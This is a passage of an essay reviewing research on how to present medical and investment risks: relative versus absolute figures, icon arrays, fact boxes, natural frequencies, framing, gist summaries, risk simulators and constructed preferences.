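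IPDAS also recommends absolute risks over relative ones, for the reason the stroke tablet illustrated. Mixing the two can mislead even more. A leaflet could truthfully state that the tablet cuts strokes by 25% and gives 3 more people in 100 muscle pain, and readers may then compare 25 with 3. An opponent of the drug could state, just as truthfully, that it prevents a stroke in 1 person in 100 and raises the risk of muscle pain by 150%, from 2 in 100 to 5 in 100. Trevena and colleagues cite a review which found that many American guidelines on cancer screening and prevention gave benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. They see no advantage in printing the baseline risk beside a relative one, perhaps because readers still have to do the multiplication.

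A constant denominator also prevents mistakes in comparing risks. People tend to focus on the top number of a fraction and neglect the bottom one, so a side effect that affects 12 in 1,000 people can seem more common than one that affects 2 in 100, although it is rarer. Bonner and colleagues recommend using one denominator throughout, and a small one if possible, because people understand and remember figures out of 100 better than figures out of 10,000. These recommendations conflict when a drug has one common effect and one very rare one. If 4 in 100 people have strokes and 4 in 10,000 have a side effect, the designer must either write the side effect as "0.04 in 100" or the strokes as "400 in 10,000".

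Risks written as "1 in X" are harder to compare because the denominator changes. The tablet lowers the risk of stroke from 1 in 25 to 1 in 33, and a reader has to remember that the larger number is the smaller risk, then work out how much smaller. When the risks are written as "4 in 100" and "3 in 100", the reader only has to subtract. People also tend to think a risk is greater when they read it as "1 in X". Bonner and colleagues describe this effect as small but consistent, and no more common among people who are poor with numbers.

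Words such as "rare" and "common" mean different things to different readers. European medicine leaflets use "common" for side effects that affect between 1 and 10 people in 100, and a patient who takes the word in its everyday sense will expect them to be much more frequent. According to Bonner and colleagues, patients understand risks more accurately from numbers than from words, though some prefer words. Some newer studies suggest that printing a number beside the word, as in "common (5 in 100)", makes people overestimate the risk.

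Even a plain absolute risk can be stated in two ways. The tablet lowers the number of people who have a stroke from 4 to 3 in 100, and it raises the number who do not have one from 96 to 97. The drop from 4 to 3 removes a quarter of the strokes, but the rise from 96 to 97 looks like almost nothing. Psychologists call it a framing effect when such a change of wording alters people's judgements or choices. Trevena and colleagues report that people often prefer the safe option when they read about chances of survival and take more risks when they read about chances of death. They recommend giving both versions equal prominence.

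Presenting a cancer screening survival rate in a second way is not enough, because the rate can improve without anyone living longer. Suppose a group of people all die of a cancer at 70. If doctors diagnose them from symptoms at 68, none survives for five years after diagnosis. If screening finds the same cancers at 62, all of them do, so five-year survival rises from 0% to 100% even though everyone still dies at 70. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that many people do not know this. A tool avoids the problem by stating how many of 1,000 people die of the cancer with and without screening.

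An icon array shows these figures as a picture, usually a grid of 100 small people. For the tablet, one grid would have 4 coloured figures and the other 3. The uncoloured figures matter just as much, because they show the 96 and 97 people who have no stroke. Without them, a picture of four people beside three makes the tablet look impressive. Trevena and colleagues recommend such "part-to-whole" pictures, and bar charts also work if each bar extends to the full hundred. They also report that readers judge the numbers more accurately when the coloured figures are grouped in a block. Scattering the figures better conveys that the illness occurs at random, but makes them harder to count.

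Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, tested seven displays on 858 people in Britain, mostly mothers, pregnant women and their partners. Each person saw the risks of childbirth in one format: an icon array of 10 or 100 people or circles, a bar chart, a pie chart, or words. Those who saw the 100-person array picked the larger of two risks 97.5% of the time, and the next best format scored 95.8%. The difference was clearest when participants compared 2 in 100 with 4 in 100, which 15% got wrong with the ten-person array and 2% with the 100-person array. This is probably because ten figures can show 2 in 100 only by colouring a fifth of a person. But 86% of the participants had been to university, and almost everyone did well with almost every format, so the experiment could hardly have found large differences.

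Other groups like icon arrays less. *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* describes workshops on dementia care in which participants preferred bar and pie charts and often found the arrays confusing. However, people's preferences are a doubtful guide to what they understand. Trevena and colleagues note that people often like pie charts without understanding them well, and understand tables well without liking them much.

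A fact box combines most of these techniques in one small table. If all the figures for the stroke tablet cover ten years, its fact box could look like this:

| Of every 100 people, over ten years | Without the tablet | With the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Have a stroke | 4 | 3 |
| Do not have a stroke | 96 | 97 |
| Have muscle pain | 2 | 5 |
| Do not have muscle pain | 98 | 95 |

The box names the group and the period, uses one denominator, states each outcome both ways, and gives the harm in the same form as the benefit. It makes no recommendation.

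### What a positive test means

Gigerenzer's best-known technique deals with medical tests. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, that a test detects 90% of those who have it, and that it also gives a positive result for 9% of those who do not. A person tests positive. How likely is it that they are ill? The answer comes from Bayes' theorem, which divides the share of people who are ill and test positive by the share who test positive for any reason:

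(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

Few people can work out from percentages the chance that someone who tests positive is ill, and a common mistake is to answer 90%. Natural frequencies express the same facts as counts of people from a single group. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, which is about 9%.

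The counts are easier because they already include how common the disease is. The 90% applies to a group of 10 people and the 9% to a group of 990, so readers must multiply each percentage by the size of its group before they can compare the two. With natural frequencies, they only have to add and divide. In *Simple tools for understanding risks*, Gigerenzer and Edwards count conditional probabilities like these among the most confusing figures in medicine, along with relative risks and percentages with no stated group.

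Natural frequencies help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved problems presented as natural frequencies, compared with 4% for probabilities. The participants included doctors and medical students.

Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave a similar problem to 329 students of medicine and psychology. With natural frequencies, 36.2% answered correctly. The most common error was to give the share of ill people whom the test detects. The researchers then asked what a second positive result would mean for the same person, and only 4.9% answered correctly.

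They compared natural frequencies with odds, which make it easier to calculate the chance of illness after repeated tests. In the example above, the odds of being ill before the test are 10 to 990. A positive result is ten times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one (90% against 9%), so it multiplies the odds by ten, giving 100 to 990. A second positive result, if its errors are independent of the first test's, makes them 1,000 to 990, or about even. The students did worse with odds than with natural frequencies for one test (21.6% correct) and better for two (10.6%).

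These results count against the strong version of Gigerenzer's claim, that bad presentation is the whole problem, because most of the failure remains when the presentation is good. His supporters can answer that readers of a leaflet don't have to do the calculation. IPDAS advises designers to do the arithmetic themselves, and readers can understand "9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill" without Bayes' theorem. That works for a leaflet that goes to everyone in a screening programme, but Schulz and colleagues point out that the starting risk has to fit the individual. In a group where 100 of 1,000 people are ill, the same test gives 90 true positives and 81 false ones. A positive result then means a 53% chance of illness instead of 9%, so a tool for both groups needs two sets of counts.

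### Making Numbers Meaningful

The most thorough check on all this advice is Making Numbers Meaningful, a review that an American team published in several parts in 2025. The team searched for research up to 2020 and collected 316 papers in which researchers gave laypeople the same health probabilities in at least two formats and measured the effect. They divided the results into 1,119 findings. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) explain the method with an imaginary study that tests how percentages, icon arrays and bar charts affect what people remember, whether they can identify the best treatment and which one they choose. This study would produce nine findings, one for each pair of formats on each outcome. The team kept these separate because a format can help with one task and hinder another.

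Pairs of reviewers then scored each finding from 1 to 10 for credibility, based on factors such as sample size, statistics and whether the comparison was fair. They called the evidence "strong" when two or more credible findings largely agreed and at least one of them scored 7 or higher. They called it "moderate" when findings with middling scores agreed, or when the findings were less consistent but included a high-scoring one. A single high-scoring finding counted as "weak" evidence, and findings that pointed in opposite directions counted as "insufficient".

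These grades measure confidence that an effect exists, so even a tiny effect can have strong evidence. Two experiments are also enough for the top grade. The "strong" evidence that patients' stories influence choices and the "strong" evidence on telling people what others chose each consist of two experiments from one paper.

Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, compare the review with the 35 IPDAS recommendations. They find strong support for using part-to-whole pictures and constant denominators, and for avoiding relative risks, "1 in X" and words for probabilities. Support is weaker for advice on putting numbers in context and on labels such as "high risk". Both groups want more research on showing uncertainty and on interactive formats (*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating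 probability*). They write that none of the evidence contradicts IPDAS. Brian Zikmund-Fisher helped write both the IPDAS papers and the review, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

Trevena and colleagues advise designers to avoid the number needed to treat, partly because it makes people overestimate what a treatment does. However, in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that it makes people less willing to accept a treatment than most other formats do. Both claims can be true, since someone could overrate a drug and still not want it. The stronger reason to avoid the number is that people understand it poorly.

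The evidence for preferring "X in 100" to percentages is also weaker than its popularity implies. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on the risk of broken bones, repeats the common view that people consistently understand "X out of 100 people like you" better than percentages. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), found strong evidence that "X in 100" makes sums about treatment effects easier. But in a large experiment by Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, who both worked with Gigerenzer, readers of a fact box answered questions better with percentages alone than with "X in 100" or both together. Some of the confusion comes from the term "natural frequencies". The review uses it only for linked counts like those in the screening example, which have a clear advantage over percentages, while other writers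 apply it to any "X in 100" and assume the same advantage.

In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) counted 16 findings in which writing a risk as "1 in X" made it seem larger or more worrying, and 6 in which it did not.

Most official leaflets don't follow this advice. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe* (Kerschner, Harlfinger and colleagues, 2026) examined 182 websites and brochures from 26 countries. Only 15.4% gave adequate figures for the benefits of screening, 13.2% gave them for the harms, and 3.3% fully used both gain and loss frames. Almost four in five used neutral language, which suggests that the authorities have learned not to tell people what to do, even though most of their materials lack the figures people need to decide.

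### What changes people's intentions

Benda and colleagues also examined whether the format changes what people intend to do, such as take a drug or pay more for a safer product. It often does:

| Presentation | Compared with | Findings | Evidence | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative difference | Absolute risks or their difference | 17 | Strong | Stronger |
| Picture of only the people affected | Picture of the whole group | 4 | Strong | Stronger |
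| Picture of only the people affected | Numbers alone | 6 | Strong | Stronger |
| Numbers plus stories of people who benefited | Numbers alone | 2 | Strong | Stronger |
| Numbers plus "most people like you choose this" | Numbers alone | 2 | Strong | Stronger |
| Benefit as fewer bad outcomes | Benefit as more good outcomes | 3 | Strong | Stronger |
| Pair of full icon arrays | Numbers alone | 8 | Moderate | Stronger |
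| Bar charts | Numbers alone | 4 | Moderate | No clear change |

The case against relative risks is the strongest, since 14 of the 17 findings point the same way and the other three showed no significant effect. The case against stories rests on much less evidence, but one of the two experiments shows why designers worry about them. People tended to choose the treatment with the highest chance of success, but fewer did so when the researchers added stories. The message about other people's choices worked when it described a large majority, but not when it gave a small proportion.

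The effect of gain and loss frames depends on what a treatment is compared with. When people consider a treatment on its own, more of them are drawn to it if they read that it "cuts deaths from 10% to 5%" than if they read that it "raises survival from 90% to 95%". Benda and colleagues found that when people compare a risky treatment with a safe one, the survival frame makes them more likely to choose the risky treatment if the safe one leads to a certain bad outcome, and the death frame does so if the safe one leads to a certain good outcome. A designer therefore cannot correct for framing by always favouring one frame, which is a good argument for printing both.

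Most of these experiments measured intentions, often about hypothetical treatments, and people do not always do what they intend. In one trial that followed patients for three months, the type of picture made no difference to whether they took their medicine or changed their habits. For single risks, Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence of an effect on intentions or behaviour only for the "1 in X" format, stories and framing.

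Trust has had far less attention. The Winton Centre considers it crucial, and one argument for plain numbers is that people trust a source that does not try to sell them anything. Of the 205 findings in Benda and colleagues' analysis of intentions and related outcomes, only four concerned trust, and the reviewers drew no conclusion from them. They set one aside because of a badly designed chart. In the second, people trusted percentages more than a "heart age" (a 50-year-old might have a heart age of 60). In the third, people found it easier to imagine a loss of life expectancy than a percentage. In the fourth, animating an icon array made no difference.

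Research on a slightly different question is more favourable to the plain-numbers view. The Communication Initiative summarises a study that found balanced messages no less trustworthy than persuasive ones, and apparently more so. But balanced and persuasive messages differ in content as well as format. The study therefore supports telling people about the harms, but doesn't show whether to use an icon array or a bar chart.

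### Can a display be neutral?

If so many formats change what people intend to do, plain numbers may do so too. Trevena and colleagues write that decision aids are "by definition, neutral", but a leaflet can be defined as neutral and still affect its readers. On this view, a designer who replaces "25%" with "4 in 100 to 3 in 100" is still nudging readers, but away from the tablet instead of towards it. A nudge is a change in presentation that steers people without removing any options.

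This objection is weaker than it first appears when applied to relative risks. An experiment that finds more people want the tablet after reading "25%" shows that the two formats have different effects, not that they are equally biased. A reader told only "25%" cannot work out how many people must take the tablet to prevent one stroke, whereas a reader told "4 in 100 to 3 in 100" can work out both that number and the 25%. Pictures that show only the people affected have the same defect, because they leave out everyone else. A designer can reject relative risks and these pictures because they leave out facts that matter to the choice, without claiming that the replacements have no influence.

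Formats that give all the facts can limit bias by showing benefits and harms in the same way and by giving both the gain and loss frames. If an icon array makes the extra muscle pain more vivid, an identical array should do the same for the stroke avoided. If a loss frame makes the benefit look large, the gain frame beside it shows how small the change is. Trevena and colleagues report that good pictures can reduce framing effects, the neglect of denominators and the influence of stories. Balance makes it harder for a designer to steer readers towards one option, by accident or on purpose, though it does not remove all influence.

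The defence no longer works when two complete and balanced formats lead to different reactions. IPDAS accepts saying either that 2 in 100 people have muscle pain without the tablet and 5 in 100 have it with the tablet, or that 2 in 100 have it anyway and the tablet adds 3 more. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that the second version worries people less. Neither version leaves anything out, and a reader can work out one from the other by adding or subtracting. Testing which version people understand better may not show which to use, because in one experiment people answered questions about a difference equally well whether or not they also saw the two rates behind it.

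Icon arrays raise the same problem. A pair of full arrays is close to this school's ideal, but it seems to strengthen people's intentions compared with the same figures in print, while bar charts do not. The evidence is mixed. Of the eight findings, four showed an increase, at least in some scenarios, three showed no difference, and one came from a study that reported no statistical test. In one good experiment, another kind of array, which shows the baseline risk and the change in a single grid, made people less willing to take a drug. If these effects are real, a designer's choice between the two arrays, a bar chart and a line of text will probably change how many people accept the treatment, and no rule about balance identifies how many should.

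Presenting benefits and side effects in the same way does not guarantee that they influence people equally. Trevena and colleagues cite studies in which pictures had little effect on how people perceived very rare risks, around 2 in 1,000, or fairly common ones, above 20 in 100. Matching arrays might therefore make a side effect that occurs in 5 in 100 people more vivid without doing the same for a benefit that occurs in 2 in 1,000. Either the benefits or the side effects must also come first on the page, and there is weak evidence that side effects worry people more when they read about the benefits first. A website could randomize the order, which would even out the effect across all its users but not for any individual user.

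Some organisations do not want to be neutral. According to AIHA's *Frequencies and Fact Boxes*, a report by an American association of workplace-health specialists, Alexandra Freeman of the Winton Centre tells communicators to decide first whether they want to inform or to persuade. A clinic that wants the lorry driver with diabetes to stop smoking may reasonably choose to persuade him, and the table of what strengthens intentions would help it do so. Benda and colleagues decline to call any format better or worse overall, since that depends on the communicator's goal. The case for informing is much stronger for a preference-sensitive choice like the stroke tablet, because only the patient can judge how much muscle pain is worth accepting to help prevent a stroke.

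A designer with two fair formats can show both to some users and see whether their answers change. Many will probably give the same answer each time, and for them the choice of format hardly matters. Others may accept the tablet after one display and decline it after the other, though the facts are the same. "Leave the choice alone" is little help with these people, because they have not yet decided how much the stroke and the muscle pain matter to them, and clearer figures will not help them decide.

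## The case for explaining meaning and simulating outcomes

Some psychologists think that people whose choices change with how the numbers are displayed need more than clear numbers. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd argue that people decide mostly by what a number means to them, so a tool should help them work out that meaning. Ralph Hertwig and others have found that people react differently to a risk they read about than to one they learn about through experience. Designers have applied this finding in tools that let users simulate the possible outcomes before choosing.

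### Two memories of one number

According to Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, a person who reads a figure stores it in two forms. The verbatim form is the exact figure, such as "4 in 100". The gist is the bottom-line meaning the person takes from it, such as "a stroke is unlikely, but it could happen to me". *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, which applies the theory to influenza, gives the example of someone who concludes that the vaccine's risk is essentially nil and its benefits are high. In this theory, gist is a product of understanding, not a snap reaction or a mental shortcut.

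The crudest kind of gist only separates "some" from "none", while a finer kind ranks "more" against "less". Reyna and Brainerd use the crudest kind to explain a puzzling result that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. People were told that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and were asked to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain option. Other people read the same choice described in deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

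Every programme saves 200 people on average, so there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one. According to fuzzy-trace theory, readers fall back on the rough gist. "Some people are saved" sounds better than "some are saved or none are" in the first version, while "some people die" sounds worse than "some die or none do" in the second.

This account predicts that the framing effect should disappear if an experimenter leaves out the words about saving nobody, because readers can still infer them but no longer see a contrast between some and none. The effect should grow if the experimenter leaves out the other half of the gamble. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* describes how researchers have used such tests to compare this account with prospect theory, in which people weigh outcomes by distorted probabilities. According to its title,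 people still show the framing effect when they read complete, matching descriptions, so incomplete wording cannot be the whole cause.

### Tools that state the gist

A gist-based tool explains what a figure means as well as giving the figure. It may use evaluative labels, which are words such as "low" or "most people" that help readers interpret a number, or it may state a contrast, such as some risk versus no risk.

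British researchers tried this with a short leaflet on bowel-cancer screening. It put quantities into words and kept the figures alongside, as in "most people [98 out of 100]". In their trial, *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge*, they sent 4,452 adults the standard booklet, either alone or with the leaflet. Among those who returned the questionnaire, 95% of the leaflet group met the researchers' standard for adequate knowledge, compared with 91% of the others. People who were poor with numbers did not gain more than anyone else, although the theory suggests they should benefit most. In both groups, 98% of respondents intended to go for screening. The trial was a weak test, because only 22% of the adults replied and those who did had little room to improve.

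The effect on choices can be larger. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) cites an experiment by Cozmuta and colleagues on icon arrays for a new medication. The arrays increased patients' willingness to take the drug most when they came with an explanation of the gist, especially among patients with low numeracy. This is good if the drug is clearly worth taking, but if the choice depends on the patient's preferences, it could mean that the explanation steered people.

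### Who decides what a number means?

Critics can object that whoever writes the gist makes a value judgement. This is hard to avoid with the stroke tablet. The writer can't contrast some strokes with none, because some people have strokes whether or not they take the tablet. "Fewer strokes, more muscle pain" doesn't show how many fewer, so the writer has to say something like "slightly fewer strokes", and a patient who dreads a stroke may not think the difference slight.

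Even the plain contrast can favour one side. On the lowest estimate, about 2 in every 10,000 children have a seizure with fever after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A writer could discourage vaccination by calling this "some risk", compared with "no risk" for children who skip the vaccine, or encourage it by calling the risk "essentially none". *The development and testing of a brief ('gist-based') supplementary colorectal cancer screening leaflet* acknowledges this difficulty, describing gist as subjective and dependent on a person's core values, emotional state, general world view and skills.

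The best reply is that readers form a gist even if no one writes one for them. If a leaflet gives only "4 in 100" and "3 in 100", some readers will take away "it hardly matters" and others "it prevents strokes", perhaps because of a picture or a neighbour's remark. Such a leaflet gives the least help to readers who are worst with numbers. A writer can also leave room for disagreement by printing the figure beside the label and offering more than one accurate gist. For the tablet, these might be "most people who take it gain nothing" and "it spares some people a disabling stroke".

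This reply works well when a gist is wrong, as when a reader thinks the tablet prevents strokes in 25 people out of 100. It works less well when two readers understand the figures but disagree about how to judge them, because giving both readers the same label goes beyond explaining the risk.

### Described and experienced risks

Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, illustrate the second line of research with a choice between a 10% chance of losing 32 and a certain loss of 3. The gamble is slightly worse on average, since 10% of 32 is 3.2. Most people who read this description take the certain loss, as if they gave the 10% chance too much weight.

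In the other version of the experiment, people see no probabilities. They see two buttons, one for each option, and each click shows a random outcome from that option. They can click as often as they like before making their real choice. Most then choose the gamble, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. Across many experiments of this kind, choices differed between the two versions by an average of 18.7 percentage points when one option was risky and the other safe. When both were risky, the gap was 7 points.

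Small samples explain part of this. Someone who clicks on the gamble seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss. But people can also underweight rare events after plenty of experience, because they rely on recent episodes or on the few they remember.

The same gap may help to explain disagreements outside the laboratory. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that, with seizures in 2 of every 10,000 children given the measles vaccine, a doctor would have to vaccinate 3,466 children to have an even chance of seeing one. A doctor who relies on experience may therefore worry little about a risk that alarms a parent who has just read about it. People also weigh warnings against their own safe experience. Of every 100 people who don't take the stroke tablet, 96 go ten years without a stroke, and their experience suggests that skipping it is safe.

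Experience can also make people more cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove more cautiously for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though not to its earlier level.

People therefore learn about rare risks poorly from real experience. A simulation could work better because it can show a user hundreds of outcomes in a few minutes, but a short one has the same problem. A user who draws 20 patients from a group in which 4 in 100 have a stroke has a 44% chance of seeing no stroke at all. The user would need a few thousand draws from each group to see reliably that 3 in 100 is lower than 4 in 100. For the tablet, two icon arrays show this difference at a glance.

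### Investment simulators

Investments suit simulation better, because a fund can produce a range of returns that most savers cannot picture from an average and a standard deviation. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) introduced a "risk tool" in which the user divides a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then clicks to draw possible returns one at a time while a graph of the results builds up. Hertwig and Wulff report that students who used the tool put more money into the risky fund than students who read a description, and judged the fund's expected return and chance of a loss more accurately.

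Participants in that experiment drew only 14.5 returns on average before the computer took over. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, made everyone draw 130. Their 105 students chose among five products, from a guaranteed return to an unprotected share index. When they chose again after the simulation, 35.2% moved to a riskier product and 16.2% to a safer one.

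The researchers also asked how likely various yearly returns on the index were, before the simulation and after the first 30 draws:

| Yearly return on the index | True chance | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
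| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

The students had been too pessimistic, and the simulation corrected much of that. But their median estimate for the worst losses was nearly right before the simulation and about half the true figure afterwards, as would be expected for a rare event from the research on experience. The average error on that question still fell from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points, as individual guesses became less scattered.

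Bradbury and colleagues ran several more experiments to rule out other explanations. In one, 80 students saw a detailed bar chart of returns before their first choice, so the simulation gave them no new information. After using it, 37.5% still moved to a riskier product and 11.3% to a safer one. When another 48 students used the simulator first and then read the description, the description did not consistently shift their choices toward more or less risk.

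### What happens after a loss

Investors who take more risk because of a simulation might panic when they lose money. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?*, tested this with 551 German adults, who made 14 investment decisions, usually one each working day, with each day representing half a year. One group read a description with a bar chart. A second drew simulated results for the end of the seven-year period. A third also watched the investment's value rise and fall during that period, which the researchers hoped would prepare them for temporary losses.

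At the start, the description group put 43.8% of its money into the risky fund, compared with 51.6% for those who simulated final results and 49.8% for those who saw the whole path. The description group raised its share as real results came in and had roughly caught up after seven rounds. Bradbury and colleagues conclude that a simulation can substitute for some actual investing experience.

The simulation did not make people calmer. Among the 384 participants who finished, the three groups traded about the same amount and reacted similarly to gains and losses. After the first result, the description group changed its allocation by an average of 8.8 percentage points, the final-results group by 9.2 and the path group by 7.8, differences small enough to be due to chance. In Kaufmann and colleagues' earlier experiment, simulation had seemed to soften the reaction to losses. This longer test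 gives better evidence because participants had days rather than minutes between the simulation and most of their results.

The simulation also left large errors in place. The true chance of losing money over the seven years was 17.2%. On average, the description group overestimated it by 14.2 percentage points, and the group that saw the whole path still overestimated it by 10.6.

It is harder to say whether people should have taken more risk. In support, Bradbury and colleagues cite participants' better estimates and the finding that those who had used a simulator were no less satisfied with their choices. But the simulated returns came from the history of the American share index, which had risen strongly. A simulator based on a stagnant market would have led its users to be cautious, and they might have been just as satisfied. Simulators therefore still require someone to decide what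 the numbers mean, by choosing which past returns should represent the future.

### Choosing outcomes directly

The distribution builder, which William Sharpe, Daniel Goldstein and Philip Blythe described in 2000, starts with the pay-offs the user would like and works back to the investments, whereas a simulator starts with a product and shows what it might pay.

The screen shows a scale of yearly retirement incomes and 100 markers. One marker represents the user, who does not know which one it is. The user places the markers along the scale to set their preferred chances of receiving each income, and a meter shows how much of their budget the arrangement costs. Placing all 100 markers on one modest income guarantees that income. To move some markers higher, the user has to move others lower. At the end, the markers disappear one by one until only one is left, which shows the income the user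 would have received.

This makes the trade-off between safety and growth hard to miss, and users do not need to know what a standard deviation is. But they have to trust the meter, because the prices come from the designer's model of financial markets.

### Animated and interactive health graphics

Health researchers have tried similar ideas with less success. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* re-examined the studies of graphics in the Making Numbers Meaningful review. Only 24 of the 181 used animation or interaction, and the reviewers sorted most of these into four types:

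| Purpose | Example | Results against static graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate experience | A spinner that users click to see one possible result of treatment | No better knowledge or recall |
| Show randomness | An icon array whose coloured figures move about | No better knowledge; worse comparisons of risks in one experiment |
| Direct attention | An icon array that highlights one group at a time | Mostly no better understanding, though one study of 36 students found a gain |
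| Encourage deeper thought | A graph that users draw themselves | Little benefit; worse choice of treatment in one experiment |

In some experiments, simulations improved knowledge more than bare numbers did. A still picture might have done the same, so these experiments do not show that movement or clicking helped.

In *Cool but Counterproductive* (2011), an online experiment, people who made their own graphs (icon arrays) did worse on several measures than people who only looked at them. The researchers suspect that working out what to do used up the attention participants needed for the risks. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of decision aids, cites a more successful example, a game in which users clicked on squares until they uncovered a person with the illness. The game narrowed the difference in perceived risk between people who were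 good with numbers and people who were bad with them.

The reviewers found no strong evidence that any of the four types beats a static graphic. They leave open whether the best designs have been tested, since their review excluded virtual reality and any graphic that had not been compared with a simpler format. Most of the health graphics showed one or two probabilities, which a grid of 100 figures already conveys well. A simulation has more to add when outcomes range widely, which may be a simpler explanation for the contrast with investing.

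Some designers use a fixed sequence of pictures to explain where a number comes from. In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) tested one on 1,592 Americans the day before Thanksgiving in 2020. It showed step by step how a 4% infection rate could produce a 40% risk of catching COVID-19 at a dinner for ten. A follow-up study found that such sequences raised trust in the data by making people feel they understood it. That feeling does not guarantee that the number is right. If each guest independently has a 4% chance of being infected, the chance that at least one of the ten is infected is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

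### Gist summaries during a search

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) combined gist with learning by sampling. Participants chose between two options they initially knew little about. Each click revealed one fact, and they could stop at any time. The researchers had scored the facts for importance, which made one option the right answer.

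Some participants worked alone. Others could type notes to a language-model assistant and ask it for a summary. For one group, the assistant reduced the notes to their essential meaning, and for another it kept the details. After each summary, it asked participants what mattered to them or what they still needed to know.

Uncertainty was low when the most important facts came first and high when the facts came in random order. It was medium when moderately important facts came early and the most important ones later, which could tempt people to stop too soon. Quan and Chin ran two experiments with 54 people each. The first used realistic choices about flats, shares and medicines. The second used invented choices, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and deducted points from participants for each fact.

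Gist and verbatim summaries both helped most when uncertainty was high. In the first experiment, people chose well at low uncertainty with or without the assistant, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary. In the second, accuracy was about the same at low and medium uncertainty, and lower when the order was random. The two kinds of summary led to equally accurate choices overall, but gist summaries led to more accurate choices in the random order.

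Quan and Chin also suggest that gist helps people stop searching at the right time, but the evidence is weak. In the second experiment, 38.9% of the gist group and 33.3% of the verbatim group stopped within the best range at low uncertainty, and 50% of each group did at medium uncertainty. None of the differences in stopping was statistically significant, and the comparisons did not include the random order, where the gist group was more accurate.

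The people with the assistant also took notes with it and answered questions about their priorities, while those who worked alone did neither. Either activity could have improved their choices without any summary. In the second experiment, people with the assistant looked at about nine more facts and lost about 28 points for doing so. Their average gain in accuracy was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 50 points for a right answer, that gain was worth only about 9 points, though they could also earn bonuses for identifying the most important facts.

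People given gist summaries were more confident than those given verbatim ones, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, even though the two groups chose equally well overall. More confident participants tended to earn fewer points.

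## The case for laying out every option and weighing values

Quan and Chin could mark each choice right or wrong because they had decided beforehand how much every fact was worth. Nobody can decide that for a patient weighing fewer strokes against more muscle pain, and the patient may not have decided either. Decision analysts such as Ralph Keeney, and psychologists such as Fischhoff and Slovic, think this is normal when people face an unfamiliar trade-off. They want a tool to show what is attainable and what the user must give up to get it. The tool should then help the user form a preference, since the user may not already have one.

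### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes some of the best evidence, an experiment he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they asked more for the second about 88% of the time. Among players who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

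Someone with these preferences can lose money without playing either bet. An experimenter sells them the long shot at their own high price, swaps it for the safer bet they prefer, buys the safer bet back at their lower price, and starts again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that this procedure worked on people who stuck to both answers.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results. They added real incentives and controlled for thirteen possible flaws, but found the same reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent, but few people choose a cancer treatment under those conditions.

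Slovic argues that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chances of winning. When the prizes were harder to convert into a price, such as a restaurant dinner or a cinema pass, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

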